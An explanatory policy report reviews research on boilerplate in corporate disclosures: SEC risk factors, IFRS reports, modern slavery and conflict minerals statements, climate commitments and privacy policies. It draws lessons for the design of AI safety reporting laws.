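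In the working paper *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu studied how judges assess such warnings. They read more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015 on requests to dismiss lawsuits over forecasts. In more than 80% of them, the judge ruled explicitly on whether the company's warnings were adequate. Judges were more likely to accept warnings that were longer and less specific. Wording that was standard in the company's industry also seemed to help, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for specificity.

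The judges' reasons help explain this. When they found warnings inadequate, it was most often because the company had left out an important risk, which is less likely in a long, general list. One judge, dismissing a suit against Motorola, noted that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already approved.

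SEC staff also review annual reports and write to companies whose reports they find lacking. Companies with standardised risk factors were less likely to get a letter about those risk factors. The staff specialise by industry, so they probably learn what is normal from the reports they see most often, and a company that writes like its competitors doesn't stand out.

In the published version of their paper, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) report that other companies in an industry borrow language more often after a judge has accepted it, and that they lengthen their own risk factors in response to court rulings. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors to help clients write their own.

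Companies choose their own wording and shareholders choose whom to sue, so these results can't prove that companies won because their warnings were vague. But a lawyer who read the rulings could reasonably conclude that a long, general list of risks is safer.

Generic warnings carry one legal danger, because a company can leave a warning that something "could" happen unchanged after it has happened. Investors sued Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, they alleged, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let that part of the case go ahead in 2023.

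A listed company protects itself by naming more dangers, so its list of risks gets longer. AI developers face a different pressure because they can be fined for breaking precise promises.

### How researchers count boilerplate

Nobody can read tens of thousands of annual reports, so researchers use software to find phrases that many companies share. It splits every sentence into overlapping runs of four words. For example, "a material adverse effect on" contains "a material adverse effect" and "material adverse effect on". People who write independently rarely choose the same four words in a row, even on the same subject, so a phrase that most companies use is probably standard wording. The software marks every sentence that contains such a phrase and calculates what share of the report's words are in marked sentences.

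Researchers have used different thresholds for how common a phrase must be to count as boilerplate. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used in the same financial year. By this rule, boilerplate sentences made up 29% of the median American report.

Two of the same researchers, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, had earlier used a stricter rule for companies outside the United States. In *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (2015), they counted phrases that appeared in at least 60% but no more than 80% of the reports from a company's home country. They set the upper limit to remove phrases that the law more or less dictates and harmless ones such as "as a result of". By this rule, boilerplate made up about 7% of the average report. The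 two figures aren't comparable, because both the rules and the companies differ.

Dyer and colleagues also measured two other features of the text:

- **Stickiness** is the share of words in sentences that repeat at least one eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report.
- **Specificity** is the number of people, places, organisations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money that software finds per 1,000 words.

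Counting stock phrases can overstate or understate how much of a report is boilerplate. A sentence that contains a stock phrase counts entirely as boilerplate, even if it also gives an important figure. Lang and Stice-Lawrence repeated their analysis without counting sentences that contained informative numbers, and reached the same conclusions. It is harder to fix the software's failure to detect empty warnings that a company writes in its own words. The method also needs many similar documents, which AI safety reports can't yet provide.

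### Why American annual reports grew

Dyer and colleagues analysed 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median length rose from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The amounts of boilerplate and of text repeated from the previous year both tripled, while the reports became less specific. Larger, more complex and loss-making companies wrote longer reports, but these differences didn't explain the trend, which was much the same in a constant set of companies.

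To find out what companies had added, researchers used a statistical technique that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for nearly all the growth, and each matched a new rule. One rule made companies explain how they estimate fair value, the current market value of their assets. Another made them report on their internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. The third, introduced in 2005, made them publish risk factors.

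| Subject of the text | Growth in median length, in words | Share in boilerplate sentences | Share in sentences repeating last year's phrases | Names, dates and figures per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value | 4,300 | 36% | 84% | 19 |
| Internal controls | 2,200 | 87% | 90% | 26 |
| Risk factors | 2,100 | 29% | 86% | 14 |
| Subjects other than compliance with SEC and accounting rules | Little | 23% | 65% | 54 |

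The text on each subject grew sharply in the years when the rule covering it took effect. The researchers also looked for the same topics in 16,038 reports from companies outside the United States, which didn't have to follow the SEC's rules. Those companies wrote almost nothing on risk factors or internal controls, and the amount didn't rise. This is good evidence that the rules caused most of the growth.

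Risk factors are the least specific text in the table. They contain about a quarter as many names, dates and figures as subjects unrelated to compliance, but their share of boilerplate is only a little higher. Companies seem to write many vague warnings in their own words, so the phrase count alone would make risk factors look close to normal.

Text on internal controls has the opposite problem. Much of it, including the auditor's opinion, follows set wording, so nearly all of it counts as boilerplate. But investors still learn something from the standard opinion, because an auditor who had found serious weaknesses couldn't honestly sign it. Dyer and colleagues suggest that standard wording might even make unusual reports easier to spot.

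The text on internal controls also became shorter after a rule change. At its peak in 2006, the median company wrote about 3,900 words on these controls. From late 2007, auditors could combine their opinions on the accounts and on the controls in one report, and the median soon fell to about 2,100 words. Using one document for two purposes seems to have removed repetition here, and investors presumably lost little.

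The researchers also compared the riskiest fifth of companies with the safest fifth, measuring risk by how much their share prices fluctuated. The riskiest companies had already published substantial warnings before the SEC began requiring them in annual reports in 2005. The safest companies increased theirs much more after the rule, and what they wrote was more repetitive and less specific. The rule made companies write about risk even if they had little to warn about.

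While risk warnings were voluntary, companies that were more likely to be sued updated them more and wrote them more readably than other companies did. The difference narrowed after the SEC made the warnings compulsory.

The fair value rule worked better. Companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, have more values to estimate, and they lengthened their fair value text more than twice as much as companies with few. The quality of the text didn't differ consistently between the two groups. Companies seem to have adjusted what they wrote to how much the subject mattered to them, probably because the rule let them leave out trivial items. Dyer and colleagues suggest that such clear thresholds might improve the other rules.

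The researchers didn't test whether investors learned less from the longer reports. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, also advises caution about any single finding, because the study is so broad. The finding that three rules account for most of the growth is probably the safest, since both the timing and the comparison with foreign companies support it.

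### Whether investors learn anything from the warnings

Warnings can be informative even if the wording is dull, because a company decides which risks to list and how much to write about each. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that riskier American companies disclosed more risk factors and wrote more about the kinds of risk they faced. The researchers also found that investors demanded a higher return when a company disclosed more, which gives managers a reason to say less about real problems.

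In 2016, Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how specific companies' risk factors were by using software to count names, dates and figures, a method Dyer and colleagues later adopted. When a company's risk factors were more specific, its share price reacted more strongly to the report, and analysts were better able to judge the company's underlying risks. Companies with more news to report may naturally be more specific, in which case specificity would be a good sign of informative text whether or not it helps investors by itself.

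Repeated text can also be useful because changes to it can be informative. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared companies' reports with their own earlier ones, using filings from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording tended to do worse afterwards. An investor who bought shares in companies that kept their wording and bet against those that changed it would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk predict. Share prices barely reacted when the reports came out, so most investors seem to have overlooked the changes.

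An unchanged warning can mean that nothing has changed, but only if the company edits the text when something happens. Investors may also be losing interest in the warnings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* cites a 2018 finding by Beatty, Cheng and Zhang that share prices respond less than they used to when a company discloses unexpected risk factors.

### When many countries adopted the same accounting rules

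All these findings come from a single country with a single set of rules. The adoption of International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) is a better guide to what happens when several countries ask for the same information. In 2005 the European Union, Australia and several other places required listed companies to use IFRS instead of national accounting rules. If harmonised requirements lead to similar, empty text, boilerplate should have increased after the change.

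Lang and Stice-Lawrence collected 87,608 English-language annual reports for 1998 to 2011 from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries, all outside the United States. The median share of boilerplate rose from 5.9% in 1998 to 7.9% in 2004, the year before the change, and then fell to 5.4% by 2011.

A trend like this could have many causes, so they compared companies that had to switch in 2005 with companies that didn't switch, before and after that year. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the 2008 financial crisis, should cancel out. They also adjusted for company size, profits, debt and similar factors. The boilerplate comparison covered about 38,000 reports.

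Boilerplate's share of the text fell by about 0.6 percentage points, roughly a twelfth of its average level, among the companies that switched, compared with those that didn't. The rest of the text grew by about 22%. In a typical report of 17,000 words, this would mean about 3,500 extra words of other text, while the amount of boilerplate would stay about the same or rise slightly. So companies mostly added new information and removed little of their standard wording.

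The fall was larger in English-speaking countries, at about 1.6 points. The effect on length and similarity tended to be larger in countries where English isn't the main language, perhaps because companies there had disclosed less before.

The extra text was mostly about executive pay, employee share options and financial instruments such as derivatives, all subjects on which IFRS has demanding requirements. A company can't describe its share options properly without saying how many it granted, at what price and when. Rules that require facts like these make it hard to copy another company's disclosure.

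Reports also became more alike in vocabulary, especially among companies that had adopted IFRS. This is consistent with the fall in boilerplate, because the researchers measured similarity by how often reports used the same individual words, in any order. Two companies that describe how they protect themselves against currency changes will use many of the same words even if their methods differ. Shared vocabulary makes reports easier to compare, but Lang and Stice-Lawrence admit that they can't easily distinguish this benefit from the effect of rules that make different companies look the same.

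Investors seem to have noticed the difference. After the switch, companies whose reports had grown most in length and in similarity to other companies' reports saw the largest gains in how easily their shares traded, how many analysts followed them and how many of their shares investment funds held. Companies with the largest increases in boilerplate and complicated sentences gained little or nothing. Managers who care more about investors might both write better reports and attract more analysts, so the reports may not have caused all of these gains.

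The improvement came from a single rewrite. In 2005, companies that had to switch changed an unusually large part of their text. They kept the better text, but by 2006 they were again repeating the previous year's report about as much as before the switch.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- Chen and Li (2015), in *Discussion of “Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, examine other explanations both for the better text and for its link with investors' behaviour.
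- Some countries tightened their enforcement of accounting rules at about the same time, which may have made companies more careful.
- The study covers only reports in English, so companies that published solely in their own language are missing.
- The 80% limit could hide some boilerplate. If almost every company in a country adopted the same phrase, the count would ignore it.

The 80% limit also affects the comparison with American companies. When Lang and Stice-Lawrence applied their rule to American reports, it excluded the standard wording on internal controls. Dyer and colleagues set no upper limit and found that internal controls were a main source of the growth in American boilerplate. So new rules seem to have lowered boilerplate abroad and raised it in the United States partly because the researchers measured it differently.

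Measurement probably doesn't explain the whole difference. IFRS requires facts that vary between companies, whereas American companies had to write about their risks and controls even when they had little to report. The fair value rule supports this explanation, because it is an accounting rule and American companies adapted their text to it. Lawsuits also gave American companies a reason to keep their risk factors general, but that reason matters much less for a table of share options.

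The IFRS evidence is therefore moderately reassuring about harmonised requirements, but it only partly applies to the AI laws. IFRS replaced each country's rules for the companies it covered, while an AI developer has to satisfy California, New York and the EU at once. IFRS also requires much more detail than SB 53 does. The EU's Model Report is closer to IFRS in its level of detail, but the public can't read it in full.

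### The SEC's 2020 rule and warnings about AI

The SEC changed its rule on risk factors in 2020 to reduce boilerplate. *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the new rule as a response to warnings that had become longer and more generic. Companies must now disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and group them under headings. A company that writes more than 15 pages of risk factors must add a summary of no more than two pages. Risks that could apply to any company must go at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

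The last requirement is unusual because it makes companies label their own boilerplate. It may not work well, since a company can move a generic warning out of that section by adding its name or industry. The summary may help readers, but it doesn't change the warnings underneath. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* describes a study of whether such summaries improve investors' judgement. The study also covers linking each risk to the figures in the accounts that it could affect. Such links would be hard to add to a generic warning.

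Copying continued after the rule. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors* summarises research by Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard on what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 in their annual and quarterly reports between January 2020 and the end of 2023. They found "follow the leader" copying, in which companies adopted the wording of the earliest warnings, and this produced a considerable amount of boilerplate.

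Covid-19 is an unusual case because it affected almost every company at once, so some similarity between warnings was to be expected. The period studied also starts several months before the rule took effect, and there are no earlier warnings about the pandemic to compare with. So the research can't show that the rule failed to reduce boilerplate in general. It does show that companies still copied when they had to write about something new quickly.

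AI is another new subject that nearly every company has to consider. The consultancy Deloitte and the University of Southern California have studied the risk factors of S&P 500 companies, roughly the 500 largest listed in the United States, every year since 2021. According to *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), 20% of the companies disclosed three or more AI-related risks, including risks to intellectual property, ethics and reputation.

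The figure doesn't measure how many of those companies have a real problem with AI. A publisher whose readers might get their news from a chatbot and a manufacturer that uses AI to draft emails could each list three risks. Researchers could investigate this with a comparison like the one Dyer and colleagues made between risky and safe companies. They could rank companies by how much their business depends on AI and check whether the least dependent ones write warnings that are just as long but less specific.

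## Supply-chain and climate statements filed in several countries

Since the mid-2010s, many companies have had to publish statements on forced labour under the laws of more than one country. These statements are the closest parallel to AI safety reports because the company describes its own precautions against a serious harm, the law mostly lets it choose those precautions, and it can often use one text for several governments.

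### What the forced-labour laws require

California passed the oldest of these laws, the Transparency in Supply Chains Act, in 2010. According to FashTrax's *California Transparency in Supply Chains Act (CTSCA)*, large retailers and manufacturers must disclose how far, if at all, they act in five areas: verification, audits, certification, internal accountability and training. Samuel (2016), in *Human Rights First commentary on series of class action slavery lawsuits*, points out that a company can comply by saying that it has no such policies. That statement would be short and informative, but probably few companies wanted to publish it. The Brown Political Review cites research by the group KnowTheChain, which found that by September 2015 only 31% of the companies affected had a statement that met all the requirements.

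The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires an annual, board-approved statement, but the Act's list of topics is optional. Australia made its own list compulsory in 2018, and Canada did the same in 2023.

| | California | UK | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Retailers and manufacturers with worldwide receipts above $100 million | Organisations with turnover of £36 million or more | Organisations with revenue of A$100 million or more | Companies that make or import goods, if they are listed in Canada or meet two of three tests of size |
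| Content | Five topics | Steps taken that year; six suggested topics | Seven compulsory topics | Seven compulsory topics |
| Where it appears | Company's website | Company's website; government registry is voluntary | Government register | Company's website and government catalogue |
| If a company doesn't comply | Attorney General can seek a court order | Government can seek a court order | Minister can demand an explanation and name the company | Fine of up to CA$250,000 |

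The laws also differ in which abuses they cover. Australia's law counts forced marriage and deceptive recruitment as modern slavery, while Canada's covers only forced labour and child labour. A company that writes one statement for all the laws therefore has to choose its terms carefully.

### One report for three governments

Canada lets a company file a report it wrote for another country, as long as the report covers the right period and everything the Canadian act requires. In July 2025 the British, Australian and Canadian governments published a shared template, Public Safety Canada's *International Reporting on Modern Slavery, Forced Labour and Child Labour* (2025), to help companies write one report for all three countries.

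A sizeable minority of the organisations that file in Canada also have to report under another country's law. The law firm BLG (2025) puts the share at 13.7% of the 5,795 organisations that filed in the first year. Mondaq's *Canada's Modern Slavery Act* puts it at nearly 17% of 4,178 organisations in 2025.

The template has seven headings. Under each, it quotes the matching clauses of the laws and lists what a company should write, at a basic level and a more ambitious one. Much of the basic level would be hard to fill with standard wording. It includes explaining what the company doesn't know about its supply chain, giving the number of forced-labour incidents it found, and saying how many people it trained. Most headings also call for an account of what has changed since the previous statement, which a company can't give by copying last year's text unless nothing has changed.

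So a template that governments designed for reuse can still include questions that call for facts. But the template is optional, and its basic level sometimes goes beyond what the laws require. A company that wants to write as little as possible can ignore it. In Britain, a company that ignores it can still meet the law's content requirements just by describing the steps it took.

### What reviewers found in the statements

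In the UK, Young and Gad (2022), in *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK*, studied 100 companies listed in London for the Financial Reporting Council, the British accounting regulator. Analysts graded each company on 90 points, using its latest statement and annual report as of June 2021. Twelve companies had no statement. The share whose disclosure was full enough to be informative depended on the topic:

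- policies: 46%
- company structure and supply chains: 42%
- checks on suppliers, or "due diligence": 39%
- risk assessment: 36%
- training: 26%
- whether any of it worked: 17%

A company can describe its policies without investigating anything, but it has to measure results to say whether those policies worked. The analysts found only 36% of the statements clear and easy to read. Longer statements weren't necessarily more informative, and some of the longest were mostly boilerplate. Many companies made broad remarks instead of giving specifics, such as whether they let suppliers charge workers recruitment fees.

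The same researchers later used software to score the statements of the FTSE 350, roughly the 350 largest companies listed in London. *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement* (Gad and Young, 2026) reports an average of almost 90% for describing policies, governance and commitments, but only 37% for evidence that the company had carried them out. The researchers offer the software to companies as a way to improve their statements, so they have some interest in finding a gap, but the result fits the earlier grades by human analysts. They also write that companies often do more than their statements show, and in those cases the company had the facts and left them out.

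In Australia, where the topics are compulsory, the Human Rights Law Centre's *Broken Promises* (2022) found that 43% of the companies it reviewed failed to identify obvious risks. Three in four of those that bought garments from China didn't mention the forced labour of Uyghurs, and two in five of those that bought seafood from Thailand didn't identify that seafood as high-risk. Journalists, public inquiries and the centre's earlier report had already described these risks, so the information was available to the companies. The sample leaned towards goods with well-known problems, so the figures probably don't hold for Australian companies in general.

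The reviewers also compared each company's promises with its next statement. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia Modern Slavery Act fails to drive race to the top*, companies had not fulfilled 56% of their first-year commitments by the second year. This comparison requires no inside knowledge and works equally well on AI safety frameworks, but only if the company has promised something definite.

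These reviewers measured how little information the statements gave readers, whatever the reason. None of them counted shared phrases, the way researchers have with annual reports, so their results don't show how much text companies copied.

### How much of a statement answers the law's questions

Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) built the largest collection of labelled statements, *AIMS.au*, to train software that could help people check such statements. It contains 5,731 Australian statements from 2019 to 2023, with more than 800,000 sentences. The team turned the law's seven topics into eleven questions, such as whether the statement describes the company's risks. Paid annotators then marked every sentence that helped to answer each question. For eight harder questions, two people read each statement independently, and a third stepped in if they disagreed too much.

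The annotators' instructions separate informative sentences from vague ones. Bora and colleagues invented these examples, based on real statements:

| Question | Counts as an answer | Too vague |
|---|---|---|
| What are the risks? | Names cleaning, catering, security and hired labour as areas of higher risk | Says modern slavery could exist in the technology sector |
| What does the company do about them? | Says it updated its whistleblowing policy this year | Says it has made sure that suppliers comply with its policies |
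| Does it work? | Says all 123 employees attended five training sessions | Says the team has spent time reflecting on its approach |

A bare claim that risks are low doesn't count either. Under the rules in *Judging by the Rules* (2025), a later paper on checking statements by computer, a company must say why it thinks its risks are low and what analysis it relied on. An AI developer that reports a "low" risk of misuse without describing its tests would fail the same rule.

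Few sentences passed. The question about what the company does to reduce its risks drew the most answers, but even these made up only about 20% of the average statement. Some of the other 80% answered other questions or gave ordinary background, so it wasn't all padding. Longer statements again didn't necessarily contain more.

The two annotators found it hard to agree about vagueness. Of the sentences that at least one of them marked as describing action against the risks, both marked only 53%, compared with 75% for descriptions of the supply chain. The standard was also fairly lenient. Almost any large company could say that it had updated its whistleblowing policy, so a sentence can answer the law's question and still give a reader very little information.

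### Whether it helps to make the questions compulsory

The UK, Australian and Canadian laws cover similar topics, but only the UK law makes them optional. *AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 statements from each country, using nine questions that the three laws share.

| Statements with at least one sentence on | UK | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of modern slavery | 55% | 92% | 96% |
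| Supply chains | 75% | 96% | 90% |
| Whether the company's actions work | 69% | 86% | 84% |
| Remedies for harm done | 45% | 50% | 82% |
| Action to reduce the risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Companies in all of these countries described what they do, which makes them look good. Where the law only suggested that they describe their risks, nearly half did not.

The row on remedies is even more revealing because, of the three countries, only Canada requires companies to say what they have done for vulnerable families who lost income because of the companies' measures against forced labour. The researchers think this requirement explains why remedies come up so much more often in Canadian statements. Those statements also contained more admissions that the company had done nothing or had no evidence, at 2.8% of labelled sentences compared with 0.7% in Britain. Asking a specific question seems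 to lead more companies to make such admissions, which are informative.

The samples are small, the companies differ, and the researchers left out statements of more than 200 sentences. They also counted a topic as covered if a single sentence mentioned it, which explains how 92% of Australian statements could mention risks while 43% of the companies in *Broken Promises* missed the obvious ones. Companies give some answer to a compulsory question, but it takes someone who knows the industry to notice that the answer leaves out the main risk.

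This evidence only partly supports New York's decision to require AI developers to describe their approach "in detail". Asking narrower questions, such as how many outside testers examined the model and for how long, would probably improve the documents more than asking for detail in general.

### Conflict minerals: companies that didn't have the facts

Some uninformative statements are honest. The Dodd-Frank Act, an American law of 2010, covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, four minerals whose trade has helped to finance armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Since 2014, companies that use these minerals have had to report to the SEC every year on where they came from. A company must first make reasonable inquiries about the country of origin and, in certain circumstances, investigate further.

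Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed all the conflict minerals reports from 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year. According to The Journalist's Resource's summary, *Conflict minerals and firms' ignorance over their supply chains*, almost 80% of the companies couldn't determine where their minerals came from, and 1% could certify with great certainty that their products were free of conflict minerals. Companies with more suppliers, or with subsidiaries in many countries, found it harder to trace their minerals. Neither a company's commitment to social and environmental causes nor spending more on the investigation made a difference.

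Kim and Davis conclude that businesses were "not dissembling" about what they didn't know. If the companies had been using a template to hide information, their motives should have mattered more and the structure of their supply chains less. Some evasion is still possible, since foreign companies were about 22% less likely to admit that they couldn't verify the origin.

After years of reporting, most companies that investigated further still couldn't confirm the source of their minerals. The share was 67% in 2015, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It was 62% in 2023, according to the GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), which used a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports. A company may have about 1,000 suppliers, some of whom don't reply to its survey, and 43% of companies reported incomplete or wrong answers in 2023.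 A small number of smelters and refiners process ore from many mines. They treat their sources as commercially sensitive, so the programmes that audit them may give companies only a risk rating.

"We could not determine the origin of our minerals" isn't quite boilerplate, because a company that had traced its minerals couldn't honestly write it. But a company could write the same sentence whether it had followed up with a thousand suppliers or sent one round of emails. The accompanying details are more useful. About 42% of companies gave the number or share of their smelters that had met an audit programme's standards, which shows how far each company got.

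Most AI developers are better placed than a phone maker to report the facts, since they run the tests themselves and don't depend on a chain of suppliers for the results. They lack the facts only where nobody has a good test yet. OpenAI admitted this about long-range autonomy in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. In such cases, a company can be most informative by explaining what it tried and why it still doesn't know. The shared template for forced-labour reports calls for nearly the same explanation.

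### What happened when enforcement weakened

In 2017 the SEC's acting chairman decided not to enforce the requirement to investigate further. The advocacy group Responsible Sourcing Network had scored companies' reports every year since the conflict minerals rule began. In its 2017 report, *When They're Not Worried About Regulations, Companies Aren't Worried About Conflict Minerals*, 80% of the companies scored lower than the year before, and 85% of the 206 in the sample fell into the two worst categories. Walmart filed no report and gave no explanation. Some technology and jewellery companies said they would carry on whether or not there was a law.

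Supply chains can't have become much harder to trace in a single year, so most of the drop must have come from companies trying less hard or writing less. The group campaigns for the rule and sets its own scoring, so the exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the change.

Kavanagh reports in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that the number of companies filing these reports fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Some people in the industry told the GAO that companies now expect no penalties, so some may choose not to comply. Others had seen no change, because customers still asked for the information.

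The rule was also supposed to require an independent audit of a company's investigation. By 2023, SEC staff guidance required one only if the company labelled its products "DRC conflict free". None of the companies in the GAO's sample used the label, and only seven of the 1,017 that filed submitted an audit. A requirement triggered by a claim gives companies a reason not to make the claim, which was also Karnofsky's complaint about Anthropic's old policy.

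### Who reads the statements

The British government intends its law to let consumers, investors and campaigners scrutinise companies, but consumers aren't much good at it. Adam Chilton and Galit Sarfaty (2017) showed supply-chain disclosures to a nationally representative sample, and people consistently rated the disclosures of companies that did little checking almost as highly as those of companies that did a lot. Chilton and Sarfaty's reasons include that the disclosures aren't about particular products, that they offer only weak clues about how workers fare, and that the risks vary enormously between industries. A reader who sees only one statement also has nothing to compare it with.

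Investors have done better. The British fund manager CCLA publishes a benchmark that scores large companies on their statements and on how they find and deal with forced labour. In its second edition, 65 companies had improved on the year before. Gad and Young found a similar pattern across industries. Companies that sell everyday goods such as food, which investors have scrutinised longest, scored 59% on evidence of due diligence. Technology companies scored 22%, though both groups scored highly for describing their policies. Investors may not deserve all the credit, because food companies have also had more scandals and any company can learn to write for a known scoring sheet. Still, outside attention probably explains some of the gap, since food companies scored almost three times as high.

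Disclosure may also change what companies do, even if most readers learn little from the text. HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders* describes a University of Hong Kong study that found compulsory supply-chain transparency had a demonstrable effect on companies and their suppliers. The campaign group Walk Free (2026) doubts that reporting is enough. It wants Australia to make companies act on the risks they find, as France and Germany already do. That would also improve the reports, because companies would have actions to describe.

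### Climate promises

Outsiders can compare a company's climate promises with its emissions, a check that forced-labour statements rarely allow. In 2024 Julia Anna Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke published a study of what they call cheap talk in climate disclosures. They trained a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and sort them into specific ones, such as "We will cut emissions from our plants by 30% between 2020 and 2030", and unspecific ones, such as "We aim to shrink our footprint wherever possible". A company's cheap talk score is the share of its commitments that are unspecific.

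They applied the measure to more than 14,000 annual reports from large companies around the world, covering 2010 to 2020. Companies with more cheap talk later had faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. Companies that supported voluntary disclosure schemes had more cheap talk, while companies that investors had targeted for pressure on climate had less. These are correlations, and investors may pick companies that are already under pressure to be precise. But the link with emissions suggests that vagueness is itself informative, since a company that won't name a figure is, on average, less likely to be cutting its emissions.

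The score detects empty promises that a company writes in its own words, which a count of shared phrases would miss, but it doesn't show whether a specific promise is sincere. A similar score for AI safety frameworks would be easy to calculate, but there is nothing like the emissions figures to test it against yet.

### The EU's common sustainability standards

The European Union tried to make companies' reports comparable by writing one detailed set of standards for the whole bloc. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards list more than 1,000 items of information, on subjects from greenhouse gases to working conditions at suppliers. An auditor has to check each report. The largest listed companies published their first reports under the standards in early 2025, for the previous financial year, and these often ran to more than 100 pages. EFRAG, the body that drafted the standards,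 reviewed 656 of the reports that year.

The standards improved comparison less than their length might suggest, because companies report only on topics they judge material, meaning important to their finances or to people and the environment. Two companies in the same business can judge this differently and publish figures on different topics. Germany also missed the deadline for putting the rules into national law, so companies there didn't have the same obligation as those in France. Readers could compare the figures when two companies reported the same item, such as emissions from their own sites.

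The EU then cut back the rules before most companies had reported under them. In February 2025 the Commission proposed reducing the burden on business, and lawmakers postponed reporting for companies that hadn't started. The final changes limit the law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which excludes most of the companies it originally would have covered. In December 2025 EFRAG proposed removing 61% of the compulsory items.

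Shorter reports needn't be worse. The Commission had asked EFRAG to favour figures over narrative text, and if the final standards do that, reports will mostly lose the parts that were easiest to fill with boilerplate. The narrower scope does more damage, because investors comparing a company with its competitors will often find that the competitors no longer have to report.

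## Privacy policies under European and Californian law

A privacy policy publicly states what data a website collects from visitors, what it does with the data, and who else receives them. Most websites serve people in many places, so their owners, like AI developers, must choose between writing one text for everyone and giving Europeans and Californians separate text. Researchers have saved these policies from before and after each new law. They can also check some of the claims by observing in a browser part of what a site does with its visitors' data.

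The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018 and covers any company that offers its services to people in the EU. The company must explain why it uses personal data, its legal basis for doing so, how long it keeps the data, and users' rights, such as the right to have data deleted. The explanation must be concise and in plain language. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

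California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020, and a ballot measure strengthened it from January 2023. Californians can stop a company from selling their data, and the company must explain this right in its privacy policy or in a description written for Californians. The law therefore allows regional sections.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks the promises in its own policy. An American company that offers everyone European privacy rights therefore takes on a legal risk it could have avoided. A developer does the same under SB 53 when it adds a promise to its safety framework.

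### One text, two texts, or regional clauses

Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, describes how several well-known companies responded to the GDPR.

| Company | Layout | What an American reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Facebook | One new policy for everyone | Essentially the same promises as a European reader |
| Amazon, WhatsApp | New policy for Europe, old one for the United States | Nothing new |
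| Pinterest | One new policy, with some rights for Europeans only | Which rights Europeans have and Americans lack |
| Airbnb, from January 2019 | One policy, with a right to deletion "in certain jurisdictions" | That some people can have all their data deleted, but not who |

Until May 2018, Amazon's privacy policies gave customers in the United States, Britain and Germany essentially the same information. Three days before the GDPR took effect, Amazon rewrote its European policies and left the American one unchanged. The new European policies suggest that Amazon had stopped tracking emails and using the location of customers' phones in the EU, which Americans could have learned only by reading those policies.

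Pinterest kept a single privacy policy. One passage, which begins "If you're an EEA user, you can", lists the rights to see, correct or delete one's data, object to its use, move it to another service, and complain to a regulator. The EEA is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Americans can also see from this list which rights they aren't getting.

Airbnb's privacy policy became vaguer about deletion. In its American policy of April 2018, Airbnb told users they could ask it to erase their personal information. The January 2019 version limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions" without naming any. Airbnb can keep that wording when another country passes a privacy law, but a reader in Brazil or Texas can't tell whether it applies to them.

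Even a shared text doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In 2018 Facebook said it would use facial recognition only for people who had turned it on. Europeans did have to opt in, but for many Americans the feature was on by default. This was part of the alleged misconduct that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019.

### Longer, fuller and more specific

Suppose a website adds a paragraph to its privacy policy on how long it keeps data, an item the GDPR requires. The policy is now longer and covers more, but visitors learn almost nothing if the paragraph says "We keep your data for as long as we need them". "We delete your search history after 18 months" would tell them what happens to their data. (Both quotations are invented.) Researchers have measured length, coverage and specificity separately, and the results are quite different.

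Privacy policies in the EU grew longer as the GDPR took effect in May 2018, although the law told companies to be concise. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, 6,759 sites in all, from January to October 2018. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018. The share of sites with a policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5% by the end of May. About 73% of existing policies changed between January and June, and half changed in the last month before the GDPR took effect.

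Some of the new text was useful. For example, more policies included contact details. Other additions mainly named a legal category. The share of policies that mentioned a "legitimate interest", one of the six grounds on which the GDPR lets a company use personal data, rose from 7% to 19%. Almost any company can claim a legitimate interest, so a visitor learns little from the phrase unless the company explains the interest.

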